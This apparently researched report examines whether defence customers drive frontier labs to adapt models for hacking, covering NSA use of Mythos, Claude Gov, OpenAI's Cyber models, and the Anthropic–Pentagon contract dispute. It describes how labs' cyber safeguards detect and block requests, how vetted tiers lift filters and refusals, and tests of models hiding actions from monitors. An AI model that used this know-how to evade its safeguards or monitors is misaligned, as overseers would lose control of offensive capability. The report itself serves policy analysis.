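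Outside experts doubt that such conditions would be enough. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asking whether an agent might damage an American water utility because an adversary was using the utility's computers to stage an attack. William Marcellino of RAND argued that current AI lacks the broad understanding of the world that lets a young soldier recognise a bad idea. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage.

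### How much of the known use is hacking

Most military use of language models is unrelated to hacking. The Radical's *Pentagon Soldiers Vibe-Code 100,000 Combat AI Agents* (2026), quoting the Pentagon's chief data officer, reports that the department-wide portal GenAI.mil has more than a million users and 100,000 user-built agents. The site is anonymous and hostile to the project, so these figures need confirmation. The documented tasks are often mundane. Army researchers used Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil to make an illustration for a press release, according to the credit in Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). An Army captain's team builds tools on GenAI.mil and Maven, Palantir's targeting software. The captain said one of the team's agents cut the time for a report from 20 minutes to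 90 seconds, and another cut an unspecified cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

| Use | Purpose | Best public evidence | Frontier lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Mostly clerical | Official statements | Gemini, among others |
| NSA tests of its own networks | Defence | Named senator and anonymous official | Mythos |
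| NSA offensive work | Offence | Anonymous sources | Mythos |
| Task force for top-secret networks | Both | Anonymous sources | OpenAI's and Google's, under assessment |
| Cyber Command pilots | Both | Named official | Not named |
| Task Force Lexington | Mostly defence | Named official | None, according to Eubank |
| Project Griffin | Defence | Official announcement | Not named |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Mostly offence | Published and leaked documents | Not named |

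Far more people almost certainly use the models for clerical work than for anything else. Among the cyber projects, there is more evidence of defensive work, which also has the only agents known to be in daily use. The evidence of offensive work consists of one reported use at the NSA, one Army programme with no known prototype, and broad statements by two generals.

No official statement or published document shows an American agency attacking a foreign network with a frontier lab's model. ECHOTRIBBLE is well documented but has no known link to a frontier lab. The NSA's offensive use of Mythos does have a clear link to a lab, but the only sources for it are anonymous. Because these agencies disclose so little about any attack, the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen.

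The number of users a customer has is a poor guide to its influence on a lab. A few dozen NSA operators working alongside engineers could tell a lab exactly where its model falls short at hacking, while a million clerks can use the ordinary product without asking for anything new. If defence customers affect models' offensive skill, they most likely do so through the NSA, the customer about which the least is known.

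Official records may also miss use that nobody approved, because an agent run through a personal account would not appear on a list of authorised tools. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), WIRED reported in October that a contractor from the consulting company Accenture had connected Claude Code to an unclassified Pentagon network through a personal account, and that the agent ran there for two months. The contractor was reportedly doing routine work, writing code and setting up servers. WIRED's sources were anonymous, and Accenture said an investigation had found that the allegations had no merit.

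### What would settle the unclear cases

The main question is whether Mythos has been only a research tool or has also acted inside foreign networks. The NSA could answer it for the congressional intelligence committees without naming a target, and the committees could publish a one-sentence summary. Warner's experience is a reason to put the answer in writing. Anthropic could also say whether its engineers are allowed to see or join live operations. An unqualified statement that they are not would settle much of what the Financial Times left open, if the NSA's secrecy rules allow the company to make it.

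The ECHOTRIBBLE contract will be more informative than the request. The programme will create little demand for frontier models if the winner builds the agent around a small downloadable model. If the winner instead pays a lab to adapt a frontier model, the Army will have become a customer for offensive skill, which it is not in its known projects. Even if only the winner's name became public, reporters could look for the company's suppliers.

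Usage records could show how the rest divides among clerical, defensive and offensive units. Any agency that pays by the token already knows how much each office uses a model, and could add up the totals. Cyber Command might refuse to publish the offensive share, but an inspector general could still check whether it was closer to 1% or 50% and report only that.

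## Whether models are trained or altered for defence customers

Anthropic has built models specially for defence customers, and OpenAI has trained models to hack better for selected users. But nobody has publicly documented a lab training a model to hack better because an army or intelligence agency wanted it to, which is the kind of case the demand-pull view requires. The nearest cases differ widely in what the lab changed and for whom.

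### Five ways to adapt a model

Suppose a model cannot get through an agency's practice copy of a foreign telephone network. The remedy depends on the reason. If the model lacks information about its tools, the agency's operators can list them in its instructions. If a filter cuts off the conversation, the lab can switch the filter off for that agency. If the model refuses, the lab can train it further to refuse less. If it does not recognise the foreign equipment, the lab can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of specialised material, such as the agency's manuals. If the model has everything it needs but loses track of the task after the third machine, the lab has to write new practice tasks and train the model on them with reinforcement learning.

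Only fine-tuning and new practice tasks add to what the model can do. Fine-tuning on manuals adds knowledge, though it is usually narrow. Practice tasks can add skills that carry over to other networks, so they matter most to the demand-pull view. They are also the hardest change for outsiders to detect.

### Claude Gov

The clearest known case of a frontier lab changing a model for defence customers is Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic announced in June 2025 as "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". Anthropic said that agencies at the highest level were already using them. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, as saying the company had custom-built them using feedback from these customers. It also cites a person familiar with the product, who said the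 models could run in top-secret environments.

Anthropic lists four improvements. The models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and are better at interpreting "complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis". The first removes a barrier for analysts who work with classified material, and the other three add knowledge or skill.

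Of the improvements Anthropic claimed for Claude Gov, interpreting cybersecurity data is the closest to hacking. An analyst might use this ability defensively, to work out from a company's logs which foreign group had broken in. An operator might also use it to interpret data taken from a foreign network. But interpreting that data is a different skill from breaking into the network, and Anthropic did not claim that Claude Gov was better than its ordinary models at breaking into systems.

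Anthropic did not explain how it made the changes. The gains in languages suggest further training, because instructions alone are a poor way to teach a model a dialect. The training material could have been the agencies' own documents or, equally, public text that Anthropic chose for these customers.

Agencies were already using Claude Gov when the CDAO gave Anthropic its award in July 2025, and Anthropic mentioned the models when it announced the award. The CDAO's first $2 million therefore did not pay for building them. Either earlier customers had covered the cost, perhaps through Palantir or Amazon, or Anthropic had spent its own money in the hope of later business. Demand-pull theorists can fairly cite this as a lab adapting its models to defence customers before the best-known contract existed, though the adaptation they can cite concerns languages and documents.

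### One model with two sets of safeguards

The NSA's reported hacking work involves the Mythos models, which Anthropic does not present as special versions for the government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that they differ only in their safeguards.

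Fable 5's cyber safeguards use a small detector to monitor the model's internal activity during every conversation. The detector passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. In one test of writing browser exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5 users with cyber access do not face these blocks.

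In Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The company says Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because its safeguards intervene so consistently. A Mythos 5 user could therefore expect about ten times as many working exploits as a Fable 5 user, even though Anthropic trained a single model for both. If the NSA gets far more out of a model than the public does, that is not evidence that the lab trained the model differently for the agency.

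Anthropic can also lift safeguards separately. It planned to give selected biologists the same model with its biology filters removed and its cyber filters still on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Varying the safeguards is a cheap way to serve customers with different needs, so Anthropic has less reason to train a separate model for each.

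Mythos 5's intended users were mostly civilian but included the NSA's red teams. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to deploy the model in collaboration with the US government. For all of these users, the change from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 removed a barrier but did not make the model more skilled.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but defence customers could still have influenced the underlying model. If Anthropic had included tasks suggested by the NSA in its main training, both models would have the resulting skill. Anthropic's denial that it explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack counts against this, but the denial predates Mythos 5. It is safest to conclude only that Anthropic did not train the public Mythos 5 separately for military hackers.

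### OpenAI's specially trained versions

OpenAI trains separate versions of its models for security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, introduced in April 2026, as fine-tuned "for additional cyber capabilities" and for fewer refusals. One new ability was analysing compiled software, the form in which programs run, without the source code that programmers write. Security companies need this to study malware, which rarely comes with its source code. An intelligence agency would want the same ability to study a foreign army's equipment.

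OpenAI made smaller changes for the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the May preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it significantly more skilled. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access would write a demonstration exploit for a known flaw but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attempt and checked it by breaking into a test server.

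In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to make it "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used all 1,507 tasks described in Anthropic's system card, the difference is about 57 tasks. Anthropic's general model, Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. The companies may have run the test differently, but such a small gain over GPT-5.5 does not suggest that special training was the main source of the model's skill.

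GPT-5.6-Cyber, which followed in August, is the best-documented case. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says OpenAI trained it to refuse less and to improve at tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining them into complete attacks. OpenAI measured refusals with a set of advanced hacking requests.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
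| GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still declined nearly all of them. OpenAI had to change the model itself. At Anthropic, lifting the filters was enough to give vetted users most of the skill. The same permission for a customer can therefore require new training at one lab and a changed setting at another. (The requests were OpenAI's own choice, and the test measures whether a model responds, so 95% is not a success rate for attacks.)

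The effect on skill was mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with writing a report, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse than Sol on harder browser exploits, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI let both models work for longer.

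Even so, OpenAI states that the model improved on some cyber tasks "that we directly trained for". This confirms an important part of the demand-pull argument, that a frontier lab will add hacking tasks to a model's training for a particular group of users. It is much less clear whether defence customers belong to that group, or whether their wishes affected the training.

### Who the extra training is for

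OpenAI offers these models through a programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier gives approved users the general models without the system-level cyber filters. Its Red tier, for which approved defenders must apply separately, gives them the specially trained models. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* describes "Daybreak Red" as an alias for the company's most advanced cyber models, so OpenAI can assign the name to a newer model.

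The known customers are largely commercial. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into products and services for their own clients, and that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the frontier models. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower refusal rate addressed security researchers' complaints about its predecessor. This is a documented case of customer feedback changing how a lab trained a model, but OpenAI did not mention any military customers among the complainants.

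OpenAI is also pursuing government agencies as users. In April it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, some from national security agencies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants go through the same vetting as companies, and that OpenAI was about to brief members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May OpenAI said that conversations with national security leaders and others had informed its approach. CyberScoop reports that the company plans to widen access to "increasingly more cyber-capable models" alongside industry and government partners.

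The market is mixed, led by civilian defenders. OpenAI's launch announcements for the three Cyber models don't name an offensive military unit as a customer, and some of the restrictions would hinder such a unit. In May, users with ordinary trusted access could not get help with stealing passwords, staying hidden, keeping access to a system after breaking in, or attacking systems that belong to others. GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive, but OpenAI presented it for authorised testing. The company had warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models where it could not see how customers used them. Classified networks are an extreme case of this, so a military operator using one would probably need a special arrangement.

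It is harder to tell whether GPT-6 Astra's restricted features come from loosened safeguards or special training. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for more users through Daybreak, which suggests that the model already had the skill. But Daybreak's two tiers include both unfiltered general models and specially trained ones, so the plan alone does not show which kind the testers have, or whether any testers work for an armed force.

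| Version | Announced | Extra hacking skill | Barriers removed | Stated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | June 2025 | None claimed | Refusals over classified material | US national security agencies |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Yes | Refusals | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Little at first, some in the June update | Refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure, later also researchers |
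| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | None beyond Fable 5 | Filters | Project Glasswing partners |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Yes, on some tasks | Refusals and filters | Approved individuals and organisations |

Claude Gov is the only version in the table made solely for national security customers, and Anthropic does not claim that it has extra hacking skill. The versions with extra hacking skill have a large civilian market, which could explain why they were developed even without Pentagon demand.

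### What engineers inside an agency can change

Anthropic's engineers at the NSA reportedly help the agency customise Mythos, which might involve any of the five changes. Ferreira quotes the phrase "specialized applications" and guesses that it means particular types of cyberattack. The reports do not show that anyone has retrained the model.

Half a dozen engineers could easily change the model's instructions and connect it to the agency's tools, since neither requires access to the weights. They could also ask their company to lift a filter. Fine-tuning is harder because it requires the weights, suitable computers and many examples of good work, but a small team could do it if the agency supplied the examples. Reinforcement learning on a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power and many practice tasks. Engineers at Fort Meade could design some of those tasks, but the lab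 would most likely have to do the training in its own data centres.

Little is known about how much of what the engineers learn reaches the general model. Anthropic keeps all traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse, and promises not to train new Claude models on it. That promise would stop the company from training the next model directly on an operator's sessions. It is unclear how the policy applies on a classified network, where Anthropic may not receive the traffic. The promise does not cover what an engineer remembers and passes on to colleagues as an ordinary bug report.

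Anthropic's system card suggests that little information about government use was reaching the company by June 2026. The company says its "limited visibility into government use" makes it harder to test realistically for hidden behaviour that an adversary might have planted in its models. A lab that cannot reproduce an agency's working conditions for a safety test would also struggle to reproduce them for training. Still, the engineers inside the NSA might know a good deal that they could not share with the staff who wrote the system card.

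Claude Gov shows that agencies' feedback can reach a lab's training staff, at least for a separate set of models. Anthropic has not said whether this feedback also improved its general models. If the company found a better way to teach a model a rare dialect, it would have no obvious reason to keep the method out of its general models. The same would apply to a better way of teaching a model to search compiled software, unless secrecy rules prevented its wider use.

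The labs' 2025 contracts with the Pentagon leave room for the labs to train or alter models for it. The pages The Intercept obtained include the phrase "iterative refinement", which could cover anything from rewriting a prompt to retraining a model on new tasks. This wording permits customer-driven training in cybersecurity but does not show that any took place. A clause naming the model version, the training method and the owner of the resulting weights would be far more useful, because it would show whether the work produced a private copy for the Pentagon or improved the product everyone buys.

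### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the magazine's source was a US defence official. This appears to be the same plan that The Daily Perspective described, but MIT Technology Review's report is stronger evidence for it because the magazine is established and had a source inside the department. The plan may still not go ahead.

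Until then, models had been allowed to read classified documents but not to be trained on them. Reading a report to answer a question leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training on it changes them, so every later user of that model may benefit from the report's contents or extract them. The training material would include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need security clearance to see it, and the department would first test the models on unclassified material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the military versions would be separate from the companies' other models.

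Training a model on secrets conflicts with the way intelligence agencies protect them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told Fortune (2026) that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant can draw on all of an agency's secrets. In his example, an Iraq analyst should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If an assistant looks up reports but isn't trained on them, software can check the analyst's clearance and withhold those reports. Once a model has been trained on the reports, nobody can reliably remove them for one user. An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but each would have less training data and add to the cost.

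This problem would probably be worst for records of past hacking operations, which the reported plan does not mention. Although the plan is good evidence that the Pentagon wants models with military knowledge, it only weakly suggests that the Pentagon wants to teach them to hack.

### Tests for customer-driven training

A lab could answer much of the question by publishing an inventory of its training tasks, with each type's share of the training and the reason the lab added it. A line such as "moving between machines in a simulated network, 2% of training, requested by a government customer" would be direct evidence of demand pull, while the same line with "requested by security companies" would count against it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives no list of tasks. It says that the training data came from the internet, public and private datasets and other models, and that "substantial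 post-training" followed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 similarly refers to "diverse datasets".

Anthropic evidently keeps records that could support an inventory, because the same system card compares the model's behaviour across subsets of its coding exercises. The company might object that a full list would help competitors and hackers. If so, it could show the details to an outside auditor and publish only totals for security tasks by type of customer.

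An independent evaluator could also compare an agency's version of a model with the public one. Outside testing is already routine for public models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the firm ran with OpenAI's cooperation, including one set on real hardware and software with no planted flaws. To test a government version, the evaluator would need security clearance and the agency's consent.

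Refusals could distort this comparison. Suppose the public model declines 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60, while the agency's version declines none and solves 75. Both solve 75% of the tasks they attempt, so if the declined tasks were no harder than the rest, the models are equally skilled despite their raw scores of 45 and 75. A fair test would use a copy of the public model without refusals. Labs have such copies for their own research. For example, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.7 to attack Fable 5's safeguards.

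If the agency's version solved more tasks under those conditions, the lab must have added skill for the agency, and the kinds of task that version did better on would indicate what the agency had asked for. Equal scores would show only that the two versions did not differ. The agency could still have had influence, because the lab might have improved both versions at the agency's preferred tasks.

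Trends over several releases could reveal whether defence customers influence training, especially trends in skills that commercial customers rarely need. Mythos 5 provides early and rather weak evidence against such influence. In AISI's tests, reported in the system card, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never completed it. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 was no better than earlier models at hiding its actions from monitors. An army or a spy agency would value both skills, so one would expect better results if Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 with such customers in mind.

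These test results are weak evidence. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and drew no strong conclusion from the industrial test. Anthropic's stealth tests concern hiding from people who monitor an AI model, not from a foreign network's defenders. The Financial Times reported on the engineers at the NSA only days before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so unless they had already been there for some time, little of what they learned could have reached its training. Their influence would be easier to look for in later models, provided that evaluators keep running the same tests.

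## Whether defence customers can loosen the limits labs set

A lab can make a model more useful to military hackers without retraining it, by relaxing its rules on what customers may do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all relaxed their rules on government or military work between 2024 and early 2026. The Pentagon then pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits and punished it for refusing. Neither limit concerned hacking, which Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed.

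### How the written rules changed

Until January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national-security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure open-source software. That project is defensive, but the change also removed OpenAI's simplest reason for refusing an offensive cyber unit as a customer.

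OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy forbids customers from breaking into other people's systems. It also forbids national-security or intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. An agency can therefore ask for approval, but the policy does not specify whether approval can cover hacking.

In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Neither version mentions hacking by states. The old list would probably have ruled out a tool for reading dissidents' email, but whether the new principles do depends on what international law forbids, and states have never agreed that it forbids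 spying.

In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence. The company kept its ban on malicious cyber operations, but it was unclear whether a lawful NSA operation would count as malicious.

By January 2026, Anthropic had a separate usage policy for the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The policy permitted "analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations, and certain intelligence collection". This account comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not dispute. The ruling is the clearest public record of a frontier lab's rules allowing a military customer to hack.

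The order does not state when Anthropic began to allow offensive operations or who proposed it. An agency may have asked for the change, or Anthropic may never have objected to lawful state hacking and only made its wording clearer. Either way, Anthropic had given permission before the Pentagon threatened the company.

The policy was also the only one of Anthropic's limits that depended on the Pentagon's good faith. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. The monitoring in Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, records a risk score for each request but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it would have no technical means of finding out if an operator broke the policy.

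### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human approval.

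Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

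On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This extended the demand to all the labs, including those that had not disputed it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel a company to supply what it considers essential. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the lawsuit, later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as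 essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

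### Two designations and four rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. One, Section 3252 of the US military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that the only publicly known earlier use of the 2018 act was against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

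| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Section 3252 | Blocked it for the time being, along with Trump's order |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | 2018 act | Refused to suspend it |
| 27 August | District court, California | Section 3252 | Struck it down |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | 2018 act | Upheld it by two votes to one |

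The spring rulings concerned different laws, so they conflicted less than they appeared to. Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The appeals judges had to decide whether to suspend the second designation while they considered it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

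The later rulings disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech. She thought it telling that the government had kept negotiating with a supposed saboteur and was discussing joint work on Mythos. The appeals court concluded that the government made the designation because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that it had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

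Other labs would draw a different lesson from each account. If the problem was public criticism, a lab could refuse the same uses quietly and expect to lose only the contract. If the problem was the refusal itself, keeping quiet would not help.

Judge Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider boycott, but the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its own contracts, a process it had planned to finish by 30 September. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to act only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. It is unclear how this affects the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and had been allowed to keep using Anthropic's models.

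On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, then, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was still in force.

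### When a trained refusal counts as a risk

The September ruling could affect how labs train models as well as what they write in contracts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks as "manipulating" the product. The court considered what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

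Refusal training is also one of the main safeguards against hacking. Suppose a lab trains its model to decline requests for password-stealing tools, because criminals ask for them too, and then sells the model to Cyber Command. The Pentagon could argue that the refusal might interrupt a lawful operation. To exclude the lab, it would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no milder remedy was reasonably available. One milder remedy would be for the lab to supply a version that refuses less. But a lab that expected this argument might supply that version before being asked.

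The appeals court was satisfied with modest evidence. Steptoe reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had taken a milder view of what appear to be the same two events. According to that court, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other case, the court said, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a comment to a software contractor, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

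The court's reasoning might also apply to other labs. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other such model, but argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. If so, a lab's legal position depends partly on its relationship with officials, which gives labs another reason not to argue with them about refusals.

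Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a reasonable worry about a model that stops in the middle of an operation, but a less persuasive objection to a written limit that the Pentagon knew about in advance and, as Anthropic noted in its brief, had accepted for more than a year.

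### Why hacking was not in dispute

The two sides' existing terms already allowed offensive cyber work, so they did not argue about it. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that threats made Anthropic relax its limits on hacking. The company allowed hacking when, by its own undisputed account, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Ordinary dealings with a valued customer may have persuaded it to loosen this limit, while later threats failed to loosen its limits on surveillance and weapons, but it is hard to be sure without knowing who proposed allowing hacking.

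The episode also shows that a lab known for refusing the Pentagon can still be willing to supply its hackers. Anthropic was blacklisted over its safety limits, but that does not mean those limits kept Claude out of offensive operations. The NSA's use of Mythos for such operations, reported by the Financial Times, therefore need not be a breach of those limits or a reversal by Anthropic, although Mythos came later and may have had its own terms.

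The two limits Anthropic kept could still restrict some hacking. Breaking into thousands of Americans' phones would be mass surveillance. The limit on autonomous warfare would restrict less hacking, because it applies to lethal uses. An agent that enters a foreign army's network and wipes its supply records without human approval has acted autonomously but has not killed anybody. If it cut the power to a hospital, people could disagree about whether the limit applied. An agent like the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE would probably fall outside the limit in most cases.

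If a lab in Anthropic's position had accepted "all lawful uses", military hackers would have gained little beyond what they could already do. But if a lab that still banned offensive operations accepted the same clause, it would replace the ban with permission for any hacking that US law allows.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces parts of the contract, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI listed three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which Anthropic also ruled out, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. None of the three concerns hacking foreign targets.

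The table compares these terms, as OpenAI described them, with Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon as the California court described it.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | None where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
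| Offensive hacking | Allowed | Not mentioned, so allowed if lawful |
| Filters | Monitoring that cannot block | Run and updated by OpenAI |
| What the lab can see | No direct view of use | OpenAI says it can check that its limits hold |

The written limits in OpenAI's agreement are looser than those in Anthropic's because they mostly follow the law and the Pentagon's own policies. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not escape them by changing the rules later. OpenAI did not mention hacking in this assurance. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the reported safety arrangements "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival on the day the Pentagon cut his company off.

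OpenAI may have kept more control through its filters. Suppose Cyber Command wants a model's help to enter the network of a foreign power company. Anthropic's policy would have permitted this, and the company could not have seen or stopped it. OpenAI's contract also permits it if it is lawful, but the request would pass through filters that OpenAI runs in the cloud, and staff with security clearances might learn of it. OpenAI could in principle block the request even if the contract allows it. It has not disclosed whether its filters on classified networks block hacking requests, as its filters for the public do, and an offensive unit would have little use for the model if they did.

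OpenAI promised in February that it would not give the department "guardrails off" models. According to the headline of The Intercept's later report on the contract, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no". A model can refuse very little and still have some guardrails, so the two can be compatible. But a customer that wants few refusals and a lab that keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards will have to negotiate over those safeguards, and the published clauses do not show what they agreed.

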